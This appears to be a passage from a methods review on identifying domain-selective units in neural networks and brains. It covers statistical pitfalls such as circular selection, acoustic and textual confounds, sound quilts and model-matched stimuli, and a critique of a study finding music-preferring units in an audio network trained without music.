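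Comparing the selected units with random sets of units tests whether the selected ones are exceptional. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) chose as few as ten neurons, using a regression that gives most neurons a weight of zero, then trained a classifier on them to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The classifier worked well, but classifiers trained on random sets of the same size, averaged over 30 draws, also did better than trivially. This indicates that information about grammar is spread widely across the network, so success with ten chosen neurons doesn't show that the information is located only there. Random sets differ, and a few draws give only a rough idea of how much. AlKhamissi and colleagues used three draws for their ablations, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues used four.

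Retraining the network from a different random start is a more demanding check, but its results are harder to interpret. Unit 300 in one training run has no particular relation to unit 300 in another, so researchers can compare the number of selective units, their depth and their effects, but not the lists of units.

### Whether the same units come back

Split-half agreement tests whether different stimuli identify the same units within one network. Researchers divide the stimuli into two halves, use each half to select a set of units, and count the units that appear in both sets. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did this with 500 sentence pairs per half. Averaged across seven models, the overlap ranged from 63 percent for the least consistent grammatical phenomenon to 95 percent for the most consistent. For a set of 1,310 units, that is between about 825 and 1,250 shared units, compared with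 13 expected by chance.

This is strong evidence against random selection, but the two halves are more alike than data from two independent studies would be, because a program generated all the benchmark's sentences. The researchers therefore repeated the selection with three other collections of sentences. The units chosen for the same grammatical phenomena overlapped across collections significantly more than expected by chance. One collection had only 40 sentence pairs, and its two halves agreed with each other less than the whole collection agreed with the main benchmark. With 20 pairs per half, the ranking is too noisy to learn much about the network from split-half agreement.

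Units that are selected consistently aren't necessarily important. Across the 67 phenomena, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relationship between how consistently the same units were selected and how much harm removing them did.

Evidence for theory of mind is less consistent. Tsvilodub and colleagues used four collections of stories, all based on material that activates the theory-of-mind network in people. The units selected using stories about false beliefs were in the middle and late layers, while those selected using stories about what a speaker means were mostly in the last layers. The choice of score also changed which units were selected. The proportion of units selected by both the ordinary and the strict score was 0.50 for one collection and 0.66 for another. The researchers found no credible difference between the effects of removing the two sets, and suggest that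 a smaller group of units within each set may account for the effects.

They also selected units on 90 percent of the stimuli and tested them on the remaining 10 percent, repeating this ten times. The difference between conditions was significant in at least eight of the ten tests with the ordinary score, but in only five to seven with the strict score. Each condition had 100 stories, so each test used about ten per condition, and the small samples may explain some of the nonsignificant results.

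### Choosing and measuring on the same stimuli

Measuring units on the same stimuli used to select them inflates their scores, as it does for voxels. Neuroscientists call this circular analysis, or double dipping.

The inflation is larger when there are fewer stimuli. If we again assume that none of 131,072 units has any preference, the top 1 percent would have an average d of about 0.24 on the stimuli that selected them with 240 stimuli per set, and about 1.35 with ten per set. On new stimuli, the average d of the selected units would be close to zero in both cases.

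In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen searched 17 language models from five families, with 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters, for single neurons selective for concepts such as Paris or the piano. In a representative model, the most selective neurons had a d-prime of about 6 on the stimuli used to select them and about 2 on held-out stimuli. The paper says selectivity "roughly halves", although a drop from 6 to 2 is a loss of two thirds. A d-prime of 2 is still high, so many of these neurons probably do have a preference. But for several concepts, the held-out score was lower than the score for pseudo-concepts, which are made-up categories that should have no neurons selective for them.

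Held-out stimuli give a fair test only if related stimuli stay on the same side of the split. If clips from the same song appear on both sides, a unit that responds to that singer's voice will pass the test.

An average over the selected units can still mislead on held-out data. Suppose 131 units have a true d of 1 and the rest of the network has no preference. With 240 stimuli per set, the top 1 percent will contain nearly all of the 131, plus about 1,180 units chosen by chance. The average d on new stimuli will be about 0.1, which may be highly significant in a test that pools all 1,310 units, even though nine in ten are not selective. Reporting how many units pass individually on the held-out stimuli avoids this.

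The same rule applies to any choice made by looking at results, including the choice of layer. Wu, Zhao and Chen added the direction associated with a concept to the residual stream and checked whether the model then favoured related words. At a layer and strength they had fixed by hand, the share of concepts that passed their controls varied erratically across five models of increasing size: 50, 88, 25, 50 and 25 percent. They then took a larger group of concepts, used some to choose the layer and strength, and scored the others. The shares were 71, 100, 79, 79 and 75 percent, and the size of the effect showed no significant trend with model size.

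The most consistent result in their study came from an analysis that did not select units. They used all the activations in a layer to predict the latitude and longitude of cities mentioned in text the model had processed. In all 17 models, the predictions explained roughly 43 to 68 percent of the variation in the coordinates of held-out cities, and almost none when the researchers shuffled the coordinates.

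### When the ranking rule determines the finding

Held-out data can't recover units that the ranking rule excluded, though it can correct an inflated score. Wu, Zhao and Chen demonstrate this with neurons that respond to numbers. In animal brains, some neurons respond most to a particular quantity and less to quantities on either side, which gives a bell-shaped curve. Others have a monotonic curve, with responses that steadily rise or fall as the quantity grows. The researchers gave each model the sentence "The number is n" for every number from 1 to 40 and recorded the activity of its neurons.

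Ranking neurons by their linear correlation with the number put only monotonic neurons at the top in every model. The method almost guarantees this result, because a neuron that peaks at 20 rises over the first half of the range and falls over the second, so its linear correlation is close to zero however precisely it follows the number. Ranking neurons by how well a quadratic curve predicted held-out responses gave a top 30 in which as many as 43 percent were bell-shaped. These neurons were common in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models and rare in the Qwen models, but every model had some among all the neurons that tracked number well.

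The quadratic rule favors neurons with broad peaks, although the researchers call it "shape-agnostic". A neuron that responds only to 7 would rank low, because a quadratic curve fits a narrow peak poorly. The exact percentages also depend on how much better than a straight line the quadratic curve must fit for a neuron to count as bell-shaped.

Comparison with randomly chosen neurons weakened a related claim, that bell-shaped neurons represent quantity whatever its written form. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the responses of bell-shaped neurons to digits ("17") had an average correlation of 0.59 to 0.70 with their responses to number words ("seventeen"). Randomly chosen neurons in the same models had correlations of 0.30 to 0.51, so only the amount by which the bell-shaped neurons exceeded this baseline supports the claim.

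The study's result for Chinese and English neurons also depended on the ranking rule. When neurons were ranked by their estimated influence on the output, removing the Chinese set worsened the prediction of Chinese text significantly more than English text in all 17 models. Only five models showed a full double dissociation, in which removing the English set also mainly affects English. The paper describes this asymmetry as reversing when neurons are ranked by activation, but each language's set then passed the test in seven of nine models, so by these counts the asymmetry disappears.

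The test used only 12 held-out sentences per language, which limited its power to detect an effect for English. The 12 models without a significant result may therefore still have English neurons.

Two findings were more robust. The Chinese effect did not depend on the cut-off, as it remained stable when the researchers varied the share of disabled neurons from 0.05 to 1 percent. The interaction between the language of the disabled neurons and the language of the test was significantly positive in all 17 models. This interaction is the sum of the Chinese set's advantage on Chinese and the English set's advantage on English, so a large effect in one language can make up for a missing or opposite effect in the other. In Llama-3.1-70B, the Chinese set scored +8.8 and the English set −4.2, so the interaction was still +4.6. The negative score means that disabling the supposed English neurons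 harmed Chinese more than English, although its confidence interval includes zero. A positive interaction therefore shows that the two sets have different effects, but not that each set matters more for its own language.

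## Choosing contrast stimuli and ruling out confounds

Correcting the threshold or using held-out data does not remove a confound such as loudness. If the music in a collection is louder than the other clips, held-out music from that collection will be louder too, and adding more clips of the same kind will not reveal the error.

### How music differs from other sounds

Music recordings tend to differ from recordings of speech and everyday sounds in at least seven ways that could make a unit wrongly appear selective for music.

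| Property | Typical difference | Unit that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Loudness | Producers keep commercial music at a high, steady level | One that responds to total energy |
| Spectrum | Music often runs from deep bass to cymbals | One that responds to bass |
| Pitch and harmonicity | Most instruments produce frequencies that are multiples of one fundamental; rain and footsteps don't | One that responds to any pitched sound, including vowels and sirens |
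| Modulation rate | The energy in music rises and falls with the beat, and in speech with the syllables | One that responds to any regular pulse, such as a ticking clock |
| Duration and silence | Music tends to fill a clip; a dog may bark for one second of it | One that responds to continuous sound |
| Recording conditions | Studios are quiet; people record everyday sounds on phones, often outdoors | One that responds to a lack of background noise |
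| Singing | Songs contain voices and words | One that responds to voices |

Simple acoustic properties can separate music from other sounds quite well. Kim and colleagues gave a linear classifier only the outputs of filters that measure modulation, meaning changes in energy over time and across frequencies. It identified music with an average precision of 0.83, where chance was 0.27. A classifier that used the features of their trained network reached 0.89.

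In *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations*, Norman-Haignere and McDermott (2018) used fMRI to scan human auditory cortex. They found one pattern of response that was selective for music and another that was strongest for music only because it was selective for sounds with pitch. A contrast of music against other sounds would pick out both, and so confuse selectivity for pitch with selectivity for music.

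Unlabelled music in the control set makes real music units look less selective. Kim and colleagues used ten-second excerpts from YouTube videos that people had labelled using 527 categories, and a labeller can easily miss a quiet tune behind a conversation. Suppose a unit's activation is 5 for music and 1 for everything else. If 10 percent of the control clips contain unnoticed music at full strength, the control average rises to 1.4 and the response ratio falls from 5 to about 3.6.

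### Simple controls

Normalising a property gives it the same value in every clip. For loudness, researchers usually scale each clip to the same root mean square (RMS) amplitude, which is the square root of the waveform's average squared value. The music preference in Kim and colleagues' network remained after this adjustment, so differences in overall RMS amplitude don't explain it.

Two clips with equal RMS amplitude can still differ in loudness from moment to moment. If one clip contains sound for only two of its ten seconds, scaling it to the RMS of a continuous ten-second clip makes its RMS amplitude during those two seconds about 2.2 (√5) times that of the continuous clip. A unit that responds to sudden loud events could then respond more strongly to the everyday sounds because of the normalisation. Trimming the silence first avoids this, but leaves clips of different lengths.

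Matching means choosing stimuli so that the two sets have similar values of a property, for example by pairing each music clip with a control clip of similar duration and average frequency. The researcher doesn't have to process the sounds, but has to discard clips without a match. The remaining clips may also be unusual. A control set with as much pitch as music would consist largely of vowels, birdsong, sirens and engines.

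The researcher needs to match the whole distribution of a property across the music and control clips, not just its average. Suppose every music clip scores 5 on some property, while half the control clips score 1 and half score 9. The averages are equal, but a unit that responds only to scores above 7 will be active for half the control clips and none of the music. If a unit might respond to two properties together, the researcher also needs to match combinations of those properties.

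With regression, the researcher keeps all the clips and measures the confounding properties of each one. They then fit each unit's activation as a weighted sum of these properties, subtract the fitted value and run the contrast on what remains. This removes only effects that the fit can represent, usually linear ones. Imprecise measurements also leave part of the confound in the activations.

Regression can also remove too much, which is a more serious problem. If nearly all the music has a strong pitch and nearly all the control clips have none, a unit that responds to music and a unit that responds to pitch will have almost the same activations. The fit will attribute most of both units' responses to pitch, so the analysis may discard the music unit along with the pitch unit.

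Testing the units on a second collection of recordings can show whether their preference depends on quirks of the first, such as its microphones, file compression or labelling habits. Music in the new collection will still differ from other sounds in features such as pitch and beat, so the test doesn't rule those out as explanations. Kim and colleagues' music units also preferred music in a collection of 165 sounds from brain-imaging work, although only 35 of those were music clips, each two seconds long.

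### Scrambling and the sound quilt

Scrambling cuts a recording into short pieces and shuffles them, which keeps the material but changes its order. This should weaken the response of a unit that responds to a melody, but make little difference to one that responds to the tone of a violin. However, simple shuffling also creates clicks and abrupt jumps where the pieces join, and a unit might react to those.

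The sound quilt reduces this problem. Overath, McDermott and colleagues developed it to study speech (*The cortical analysis of speech-specific temporal structure*, 2015). The quilting algorithm works on a cochleagram, which shows the energy at each frequency over time and imitates the output of the inner ear.

1. Divide the recording into segments of equal length. The study used lengths from 30 to 960 milliseconds.
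2. Choose a random segment, k, to begin the quilt.
3. Compare the last 30 milliseconds of segment k with the first 30 milliseconds of every unused segment n. The size of the change, d(k, n), is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two pieces of cochleagram.
4. Calculate the same quantity for the segment that followed k in the original recording, d(k, k+1).
5. Add the unused segment whose change is closest in size to the original one, leaving out k+1 itself. In symbols, choose the n that minimises |d(k, n) − d(k, k+1)|.
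6. Repeat from step 3 with the segment just added, until the quilt is long enough.
7. Move each boundary by up to 15 milliseconds so that the two waveforms line up, then fade from one segment into the next over 30 milliseconds.

Suppose the quilt begins with segment 3, and the change from segment 3 to segment 4 in the original has size 10. If the changes from segment 3 to segments 1, 2, 5 and 6 are 25, 11, 7 and 18, the algorithm chooses segment 2 because 11 is closest to 10. Always choosing the segment with the smallest change, here segment 5, would make the quilt smoother than the original.

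The result resembles the source within each segment and at the joins, but not over longer stretches. Speech cut into 30-millisecond segments keeps its overall spectrum but loses its syllables, while 960-millisecond segments preserve most syllables and many words.

Overath and colleagues made quilts from German speech and played them to English speakers who knew no German, so word meanings could not affect the response. In a region of the temporal lobe on both sides of the brain, the response grew as the segments lengthened from 30 to 480 milliseconds and then levelled off. Segment length made little difference in the area that includes primary auditory cortex, the first cortical stage of sound processing.

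Quilting can introduce its own confound. The quilts with short segments had somewhat less modulation at 3 to 5 cycles per second, the rate at which syllables alternate, so a region tuned to that rate could have produced the same result. Overath and colleagues therefore made quilts from synthetic sounds that had the same modulation as speech but did not otherwise resemble it. The speech region responded less to these quilts than to even the speech quilts with the shortest segments, and segment length had no significant effect on its response to them.

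Other controls narrowed the explanation. Quilts of barking dogs, footsteps and similar sounds evoked a much weaker response, and segment length affected it less. Speech quilts with the pitch removed showed about the same effect as ordinary speech, so intonation was not the cause. The researchers also played speech at double speed, which fits 480 milliseconds of speech into 240. If the levelling-off reflected the structure of speech, it should have moved to 240 milliseconds. It stayed near 480, which suggests that it reflects how long a stretch of sound the region analyses.

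Quilts are made by cutting a recording into segments and reordering them. Kim and colleagues found that their music units respond more to quilts of music as the segments get longer, which shows sensitivity to longer structure. To attribute this to musical structure, a study also has to show that segment length has a smaller effect for quilts of other sounds. Units might also respond less to short-segment quilts simply because the sounds are unfamiliar. These quilts are unlike anything in the training data, and listeners in Overath and colleagues' study rated them as less natural.

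### Synthetic sounds matched to a model

Scrambled sounds preserve any structure that fits within a segment. In model matching, the researcher instead chooses a set of acoustic measurements and synthesises a new sound that matches the original on those measurements but is otherwise unconstrained. If a brain region or unit responds only to the measured properties, it should respond equally to both sounds.

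Norman-Haignere and McDermott used a standard two-stage model of hearing. It first turns a sound into a cochleagram, then passes the cochleagram through a bank of filters, each tuned to a particular frequency and to a particular rate of change over time, across frequencies, or both. They recorded a histogram of each filter's outputs over the whole sound. They then repeatedly adjusted a noise signal until its histograms matched the original's.

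A histogram records how often each value occurs but not when. The sequences 1, 1, 5, 1 and 5, 1, 1, 1 have the same histogram, so they have the same average (2), the same average square (7), and the same average of any other function of the individual values. The researchers therefore did not need to know how a neuron converts a filter's output into a firing rate, as long as the measured response is a sum of such rates averaged over time. fMRI roughly meets that condition because it is too slow to follow a short sound. The music network's average-pooled units also average over time, so the same test suits them.

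The matched sounds often seem unnatural. They keep the rates and frequencies of speech and music but lack recognisable speech sounds and melodies. Norman-Haignere and McDermott scanned people while they listened to 36 natural sounds and their matched versions. For each response, they calculated an error by dividing its squared differences between natural sounds and their matches by the squared differences expected if the pairs were unrelated. An error of 0 means identical responses, and 1 means no correspondence.

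The researchers summarised the scans with six response patterns from their earlier work. After correction for measurement noise, the error was 0.55 for the music-selective pattern, 0.45 for the speech-selective pattern, and between 0.06 and 0.26 for the other four. One of those four, which responds more strongly to music because of its pitch, had an error of 0.19, so the filter model explains it far better than it explains the music-selective pattern.

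This is good evidence that music selectivity in the human brain involves more than modulation. Modulation does contribute, since the music-selective pattern responded more to matched music than to matched versions of other sounds, though less than to real music. The correlation between responses to natural and matched sounds therefore remained high even though the responses to matched sounds were much weaker, so reporting only the correlation would have missed the main result.

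The experiment also shows how regression can mislead. Norman-Haignere and McDermott used the filter outputs to predict responses to natural sounds left out of the fit. The predictions were fairly accurate even in regions that responded very differently to natural sounds and their matches. A natural sound and its match have the same filter statistics, so a response driven by those statistics would be the same for both. The predictions succeeded because music and speech have characteristic modulation as well as the properties that drive these regions. Subtracting the predictions would have removed much of the real selectivity for music.

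In *Distinct higher-order representations of natural sounds in human and ferret auditory cortex*, Landemard, Bimbard and colleagues (2021) played the same natural and matched sounds to ferrets and tracked blood flow in the brain with ultrasound. The table gives the error for one example location in each area.

| Species | Primary auditory cortex | Non-primary auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Ferret | 0.084 | 0.13 |
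| Human | 0.080 | 0.67 |

As in the examples, the error was close to zero in most of the ferrets' auditory cortex, while in humans it rose with distance from the primary area. The rise was smaller in every ferret than in any of the 12 people. Natural and synthetic ferret calls also produced similar responses, so the result doesn't depend on the ferrets' indifference to human sounds.

One response pattern in the ferrets was nevertheless strongest for speech. Their brains responded almost equally to natural sounds and their matches, so this pattern probably reflects tuning to modulation. A contrast between speech and other sounds could therefore identify a "speech region" in an animal that doesn't understand speech.

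Model matching rules out only the features measured by the chosen model. A unit that responds more to real music than to its match might be responding to melody or to some simpler property that the filters don't measure. Landemard and colleagues add that speech and music may be more complex than other sounds and so lose more in the synthesis, in which case a large error could reflect complexity in general rather than something specific to speech or music.

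### What differs between the texts

Two sets of texts can differ in token count, word frequency, how predictable each token is from those before it, and how closely they resemble text in the training data. Predictability is a particular concern because language models learn by predicting the next token. A unit that reflects the model's confidence could look like a unit for language or reasoning.

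The contrast between sentences and non-words combines all these differences. AlKhamissi and colleagues used 12 words or 12 non-words in every text, but the non-words would normally take up more tokens. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, usually keeps a common word whole and breaks an unfamiliar string such as "comblision" into several pieces.

To correct for this, AlKhamissi and colleagues cut every text to at most 12 tokens. Each text originally had 12 words, and each word needs at least one token, so the two sets now have almost the same number of tokens but different numbers of words. If a non-word takes 2.5 tokens on average, only about five fit. The activation comes from the last token, which is at or near the end of a sentence in one set but may be in the middle of a non-word in the other. A unit that responds to the ends of words or sentences would therefore pass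 the test.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested the units on scrambled real words and on sentences with invented content words, such as "the bonter melivered the perlen". As in the brain, responses were highest for ordinary sentences, lower for these two conditions and lowest for scrambled non-words. That order fits a response to meaning and grammar, but predictability would probably produce much the same order. The lower responses to computer code and equations, matched to the sentences in number of tokens, are more informative. Code is common in the training data of recent models and often predictable, so familiarity and predictability seem unlikely to explain the whole preference for sentences. A further control would repeat the same few non-words several times, because a model can learn to predict the repetition without using meaning.

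The theory-of-mind contrast compares false-belief stories with a control, false-photograph stories. In a false-belief story, a character believes something that is no longer true, while in a false-photograph story, a photograph, map or text is out of date. Both require the reader to keep an outdated representation separate from the present facts, but only the false-belief story involves a mind.

Jamaa and colleagues note, however, that the false-photograph stories have no human agents. A unit could therefore pass the test by responding to names, families or verbs such as "believe" and "expect" rather than to mental states. In the one pair that AlKhamissi and colleagues print, the belief story is about a family going home from a game, and the other is about books on a country's economy. These two stories are 38 and 36 words long, but neither team reports matching the two sets for length in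 words or tokens. A control story in which the same character holds a true belief would keep the people and most of the vocabulary.

Small sets add to the problem. If half of all such stories have some incidental feature, such as a number, two random sets of ten will have it in equally many stories only about 18 percent of the time. The counts will differ by four or more about 12 percent of the time. Texts have many incidental features, so some are bound to be badly unbalanced.

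The arithmetic contrast compares hard problems with easy ones. In the human version, hard additions have results above 20 and easy ones have results below 10. For language models, AlKhamissi and colleagues drew two numbers from 100 to 200 for hard problems and from 1 to 20 for easy ones, with addition and subtraction equally likely. One of their easy examples, 7 + 15, would have counted as hard in the human version.

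The hard problems contain larger numbers as well as harder calculations. Wu, Zhao and Chen found neurons in language models that become steadily more active as the number in a sentence grows, and such neurons could pass the test without doing any arithmetic. The hard problems can also contain more tokens, depending on the model's tokenizer. A tokenizer that splits every digit produces nine number tokens for "151 + 192" with the answer 343, but five for "7 + 15" with the answer 22. A tokenizer that keeps up to three digits together produces three for both. Because the researchers average over all tokens, splitting the digits also gives numbers more weight in the hard condition.

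It is also unclear how much harder the problems are for a model, because the team defined difficulty by the size of the numbers and included the answer in the text. A better-matched contrast would use three-digit numbers in both sets and vary the need to carry. For example, 142 + 135 requires no carrying, while 158 + 167 requires it twice.

Jamaa and colleagues recommend a broader set of stimuli, adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks to addition and subtraction. For theory of mind, they propose adding 48 stories about physical or emotional pain and 48 versions without the pain, then keeping the units that both contrasts select. Because people can appear in both versions of a pain story, this would help exclude units that respond merely to the presence of people. More variety balances incidental features, but it won't remove a difference that every pair shares. If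 the hard problem always has the larger numbers, even a thousand pairs won't separate difficulty from number size.

### How much to control

Harmonicity can count as a confound or as part of what makes a sound music. A siren is harmonic but isn't music, so a unit that responds to both sirens and music isn't a music unit. But most music depends on harmonic tones, and a music unit may well use them. If a researcher matches the music and control sets on pitch, beat, timbre, melody and every other property of music, the control set will also be music and there will be no contrast left to test.

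One way to avoid this confound is to vary harmonicity and music separately. The table shows invented activations for a unit that responds to pitch and one that responds to music.

| Sound | Example | Pitch unit | Music unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitched music | Violin piece | 5 | 5 |
| Unpitched music | Drum solo | 1 | 5 |
| Pitched sound, not music | Siren | 5 | 1 |
| Unpitched sound, not music | Rain | 1 | 1 |

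This design distinguishes the two units without removing pitch from music. A unit that needs both pitch and a beat would respond to the violin but not to the drums or the siren. Whether to call it a music unit depends on the definition of music, so the researcher should decide beforehand which properties belong to the domain.

Natural stimuli are useful because tight control can remove features that a domain needs. te Rietmolen, Mercier and colleagues (2024), in *Speech and music recruit frequency-specific distributed and overlapping cortical networks*, point out that a phrase of speech usually lasts less than a second and a melodic phrase about ten times as long. A two-second clip can therefore hold a whole phrase of speech but only a fragment of a melody. They also argue that simple tunes on a synthesiser mainly engage pitch processing. For these reasons, they recorded from electrodes in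 patients' brains during ten minutes of continuous speech and ten minutes of music, and found that responses to speech and music were mostly shared. Natural stimuli also suit networks, which learned from natural recordings and texts and may respond erratically to artificial ones.

Such stimuli differ in many ways, so nobody can tell which difference caused a response. The journal *eLife* judged the evidence in the study by te Rietmolen and colleagues solid but somewhat incomplete, partly because the study lacked control over low-level acoustics. Poor control can also make responses look more alike than they are. That study used pure tones or isolated syllables as its baseline, so a response to any rich, continuous sound could count as shared between speech and music.

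A positive result is easier to interpret when the stimuli are closely matched. In many of the pairs that Kryvosheieva and colleagues used, the two sentences differ by one word, and that word decides whether the sentence is grammatical. A consistent difference in activation between such sentences has few explanations other than grammaticality. But this works only for domains that a small change can add or remove. It doesn't work for music, because a piece with one note changed is still music.

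A network can process thousands of stimuli with little compute, so a study can use both approaches. It can select units with varied natural recordings and then test them on quilts, model-matched sounds and combinations such as those in the table. A unit that prefers natural music but responds just as strongly to the matched versions is probably tuned to modulation. If a unit responds weakly to every synthetic sound, even matched versions of sounds that normally activate it only through their modulation, the weak response is more likely due to the stimuli being artificial.

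## Music-selective units in a network trained without music

Kim and colleagues applied several of these controls to one small network in a study published in *Nature Communications* in January 2024. They claim that a network can develop units that prefer music without any music in its training data, as a by-product of learning to recognise other sounds. The evidence for the preference is good, but the evidence that the units respond to something specific to music is weaker. The network also needs these units to detect sounds that aren't music.

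### The network and its training data

The network receives each ten-second clip as a log-Mel spectrogram, which shows the energy in 64 frequency bands up to 8,000 hertz, measured every 12.5 milliseconds. The network has four convolutional layers, and the 256 units are the averaged outputs of the last layer. Two more layers turn these averages into a score for each category of sound.

The network has about 1.3 million parameters, compared with 81 million in an earlier network that other researchers trained on the same set of clips. The smaller network detects sounds less well, with a mean average precision of 0.152 versus 0.221 for the larger one. Average precision measures how near the correct clips are to the top of a ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the proportion of clips that are correct. The researchers trained each version of their network five times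 from different random starts.

The labelled YouTube clips come from Google's AudioSet collection. Kim and colleagues used 17,902 clips for training and 17,585 for testing. To remove music from the training data, they dropped every clip with a label from AudioSet's music branch or one of nine vocal labels, such as singing, humming and rapping. They then checked the remaining training clips and removed another 507, about 4.5 percent, with music that had not been labelled, often because it was brief or quiet.

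Filtering by label alone would have left a good deal of music in the data. Orhan, Boubenec and King (2025), in *The detection of algebraic auditory structures emerges with self-supervised learning*, filtered AudioSet this way to train a different network on environmental sounds. They estimate that the remaining data was still 6 percent music and 9 percent speech. If music also made up 6 percent of the duration, their 622 hours of "environmental" sound included about 37 hours of music.

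Removing all music from the training data still leaves sounds with pitch and rhythm. AudioSet has categories for sirens, birdsong and ringing telephones, so a network can learn about harmonics and regular pulses from clips without music.

### How strongly the units prefer music

Kim and colleagues ranked the 256 units by MSI on the test clips, kept the top 12.5 percent, and measured those units' response ratio on the training split with its music clips restored. The training split isn't ideal held-out data, because the network had already learned from its non-music clips, but this seems to have mattered little. After the researchers equalised loudness, the ratio was 1.97 on the training split and 1.95 on the test clips they had used to choose the units.

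They applied the same selection to networks trained with music, to networks with random weights, and to a fixed bank of 263 Gabor filters, which measure modulation without any training. The table shows the response ratios on AudioSet and on the 165 short sounds from brain-imaging work.

| Source of the units | AudioSet, training split | 165 new sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained without music | 2.07 | 1.88 |
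| Networks trained with music | no significant difference from 2.07 | 1.61 |
| Networks with random weights | significantly lower | 1.03 |
| Gabor filters | 1.12 | 0.95 |

The random networks are the essential baseline for top-k selection. Their highest-ranked units barely distinguished music from other sounds in the new collection, which is good evidence that training produced the trained network's preference for music. The second collection was also valuable for testing the Gabor filters, because those that slightly preferred music on AudioSet responded slightly less to music than to other sounds on the new clips.

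Oddly, networks trained with music scored lower on the new sounds than networks trained without it. This difference could easily be chance, because its one-tailed p is 0.030 and it was one of three such comparisons. Kim and colleagues also warn that the collection contains only 70 seconds of music.

Running the same procedure for other sound categories gives another baseline. In networks trained without music or speech, the top units for music had a ratio of 1.77, compared with 1.31 for the top speech units. In the networks trained without music, the effects for vehicle, animal and water sounds were weaker than for music, even though the training data included all three categories. The ranking rule was the same for every category, so it does not explain the stronger result for music.

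Loudness doesn't explain the units' selectivity for music. The researchers turned the music down in steps while leaving the other sounds unchanged. When the music had 1/64 the power of the other sounds (about 18 decibels quieter), the ratio was still 1.70.

A ratio of about 2 still means that the units respond to other sounds about half as strongly as to music. *How AI gets musical instinct*, the team's summary for general readers, overstates the result by calling the response to sounds such as speech and machinery "minimal". The units are music-preferring by the definitions of te Rietmolen and colleagues, who call a population "selective" if it contributes to only one domain and "preferred" if it contributes to two domains but more to one of them.

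The 165 sounds fall into 11 categories, including instrumental music and vocal music. In all five networks, the selected units responded more on average to each kind of music than to any of the nine other categories. This is a stronger result than a contrast with a pooled control set, but it is an average across units. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain*, a study of vision, requires each unit to respond more to its category than to every other one, with a t-value above 7, and then checks the selected units on a second set of images. Some of the music units might not pass a similar test.

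### Quilts of music and of other sounds

To test whether the units respond to the order of events in music, Kim and colleagues made quilts with segments of 50 to 1,600 milliseconds. The music units' average response was 0.768 for the original music, 0.775 for quilts with 800-millisecond segments and 0.599 for quilts with 50-millisecond segments, 22 percent below the original. In all five networks, the response was lower than for the original at segment lengths of 50, 100 and 200 milliseconds, but it did not drop significantly at 400 milliseconds or longer. Units outside the music group responded about equally at every segment length, so quilting doesn't simply reduce activity throughout the layer.

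The music units therefore respond to structure that lasts up to a few hundred milliseconds. At 120 beats per minute one beat lasts 500 milliseconds, so that structure is closer in length to a note than to a melody. The limit probably comes from the network's design. Each filter output depends on a short stretch of the clip, and the averaging that follows discards the order of the outputs. Rearranging segments much longer than that stretch therefore changes only the outputs near the joins.

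Quilts of other sounds also lowered the music units' response at 50, 100 and 200 milliseconds in all five networks, so at least part of the effect isn't specific to music. The researchers point out that segment length and response correlated at 0.60 for music and only 0.38 for other sounds. The reported p-values are consistent with 30 data points per correlation, from six segment lengths in each of five networks. If those points were independent, the two correlations would differ by this much about 28 percent of the time by chance. Points from the same network aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. A better test would compare the size of the drop for music and for other sounds within each network.

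### Networks trained on random labels or without speech

Kim and colleagues propose that the preference arises because the features that help a network recognise new examples of natural sounds also happen to suit music. To test this, they trained networks on the same clips with randomly assigned labels, which the networks could only memorise. The networks' average precision was above 0.95 on the training clips and at chance on new ones.

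The researchers again selected the top 12.5 percent of units by MSI, using the correct labels for music. In the memorising networks, these units responded almost equally to music quilts of every segment length. Their responses differed significantly from those of the units in the ordinary networks for segments of 50 and 100 milliseconds, but not for longer ones. Sensitivity to short-term structure therefore seems to require learning something that applies to new sounds.

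The experiment provides less evidence about the preference for music itself. When the researchers plotted the 256 activations for each clip in two dimensions, music and other sounds still formed partly separate clusters in the memorising networks. Some of this separation may therefore come from fitting the training clips, even when the network learns no general rule.

Removing speech as well as music from the training data had a smaller effect on the preference, which fell from 2.07 to 1.77, but made the units less sensitive to segment length. The researchers conclude that speech helps a network learn the longer-range structure of music. The lower sensitivity could also result from having less training data, because speech is one of the largest categories in the collection. Removing an equal number of other clips instead would distinguish the two explanations.

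### Removing the music units

In the ablation test, Kim and colleagues set the music units to zero and measured how well the network detected every category except music. Performance fell more than when they removed the same number of units with intermediate MSI or with the lowest MSI, and more than when they removed the units with the strongest average response. The last comparison is useful because zeroing a very active unit changes the next layer's input more than zeroing a quiet one, regardless of what information the unit carries.

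The units respond more strongly to music, but the network relies on them to detect other sounds. They therefore aren't domain-specific if that means that removing them mainly harms one domain. The experiment couldn't have established this kind of domain specificity for music, because a network with no training on music has no music detection to impair.

The units carry information about music, although the network's task does not require it. A linear classifier given only their activations identified music with an average precision of 0.832, significantly better than classifiers that used units with intermediate MSI. Kim and colleagues interpret the two results as evidence that music and natural sounds share key features. They contrast their finding with earlier studies in which a unit's class selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance, and suggest that the music units matter because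 they represent general features of sound rather than one class.

The ablation result has another possible explanation. The paper describes leaving the music categories out of the performance measure, but it doesn't mention removing the clips that contain music. If those clips remained in the test, the units might have helped by keeping the network from mistaking music for a siren or a ringing telephone. Repeating the test on clips without music would show whether the units also help the network tell other sounds apart.

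### How far simple acoustic features explain the result

The Gabor filters carry more information about music than their low response ratios suggest. Linear classifiers identified music with an average precision of 0.828 using the filters and 0.887 using all 256 network units. Combining the two sets of features gave 0.894, so the filters contain little information about music that the network lacks. The music units alone scored 0.832, about the same as the full set of Gabor filters. Training appears to concentrate the information in fewer units and add a moderate amount to it.

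Kim and colleagues also cite a t-SNE plot of the filter outputs as evidence against the Gabor explanation. t-SNE arranges points in two dimensions so that similar ones stay close together, and the plot showed no clear separation between music and other sounds. But their own classifier separated the two fairly well using the same outputs, so the plot doesn't reliably show what information the outputs contain.

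The response ratios may also exaggerate the network's advantage, because a filter that gives a substantial output for every sound has a ratio near 1 even if its output reliably rises for music.

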